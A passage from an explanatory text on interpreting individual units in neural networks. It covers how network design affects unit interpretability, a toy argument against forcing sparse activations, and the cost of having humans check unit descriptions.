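Units don't have this problem, since their number is fixed and anyone who has the weights will find the same ones. Goh and colleagues also found CLIP's units more interpretable than random directions, although they describe this as an impression rather than a measurement.

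A network's design affects how easy its units are to interpret. Bills and colleagues got better descriptions of units after training models with different activation functions. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found a single unit for base64 in a model with a different design from the small 2023 model. In the 2023 model, the closest unit also responded to code and web addresses. A concept that has its own unit in one network can therefore share units with other concepts in another.

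This suggests training networks so that each unit has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues tried to do so by allowing very few units to be active at once, and gave up. They explain why with a single unit that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the unit responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average errors, by the usual measure for language models, are

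¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The unit with two meanings gives better predictions, even though no concepts overlap in the way superposition requires. This is an argument against limiting how many units are active, but it does not rule out other ways of making units clearer, such as removing most of the connections between them.

Researchers have also kept improving how they test labels for units. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen (2026) planned a study in which three people would judge each of 180 inputs per unit, at a cost of about $2.20 per description. The expected error in the resulting correlation was still 20 to 25 percent. At that price, checking one description for every unit that OpenAI labelled in GPT-2 XL would cost about $680,000.
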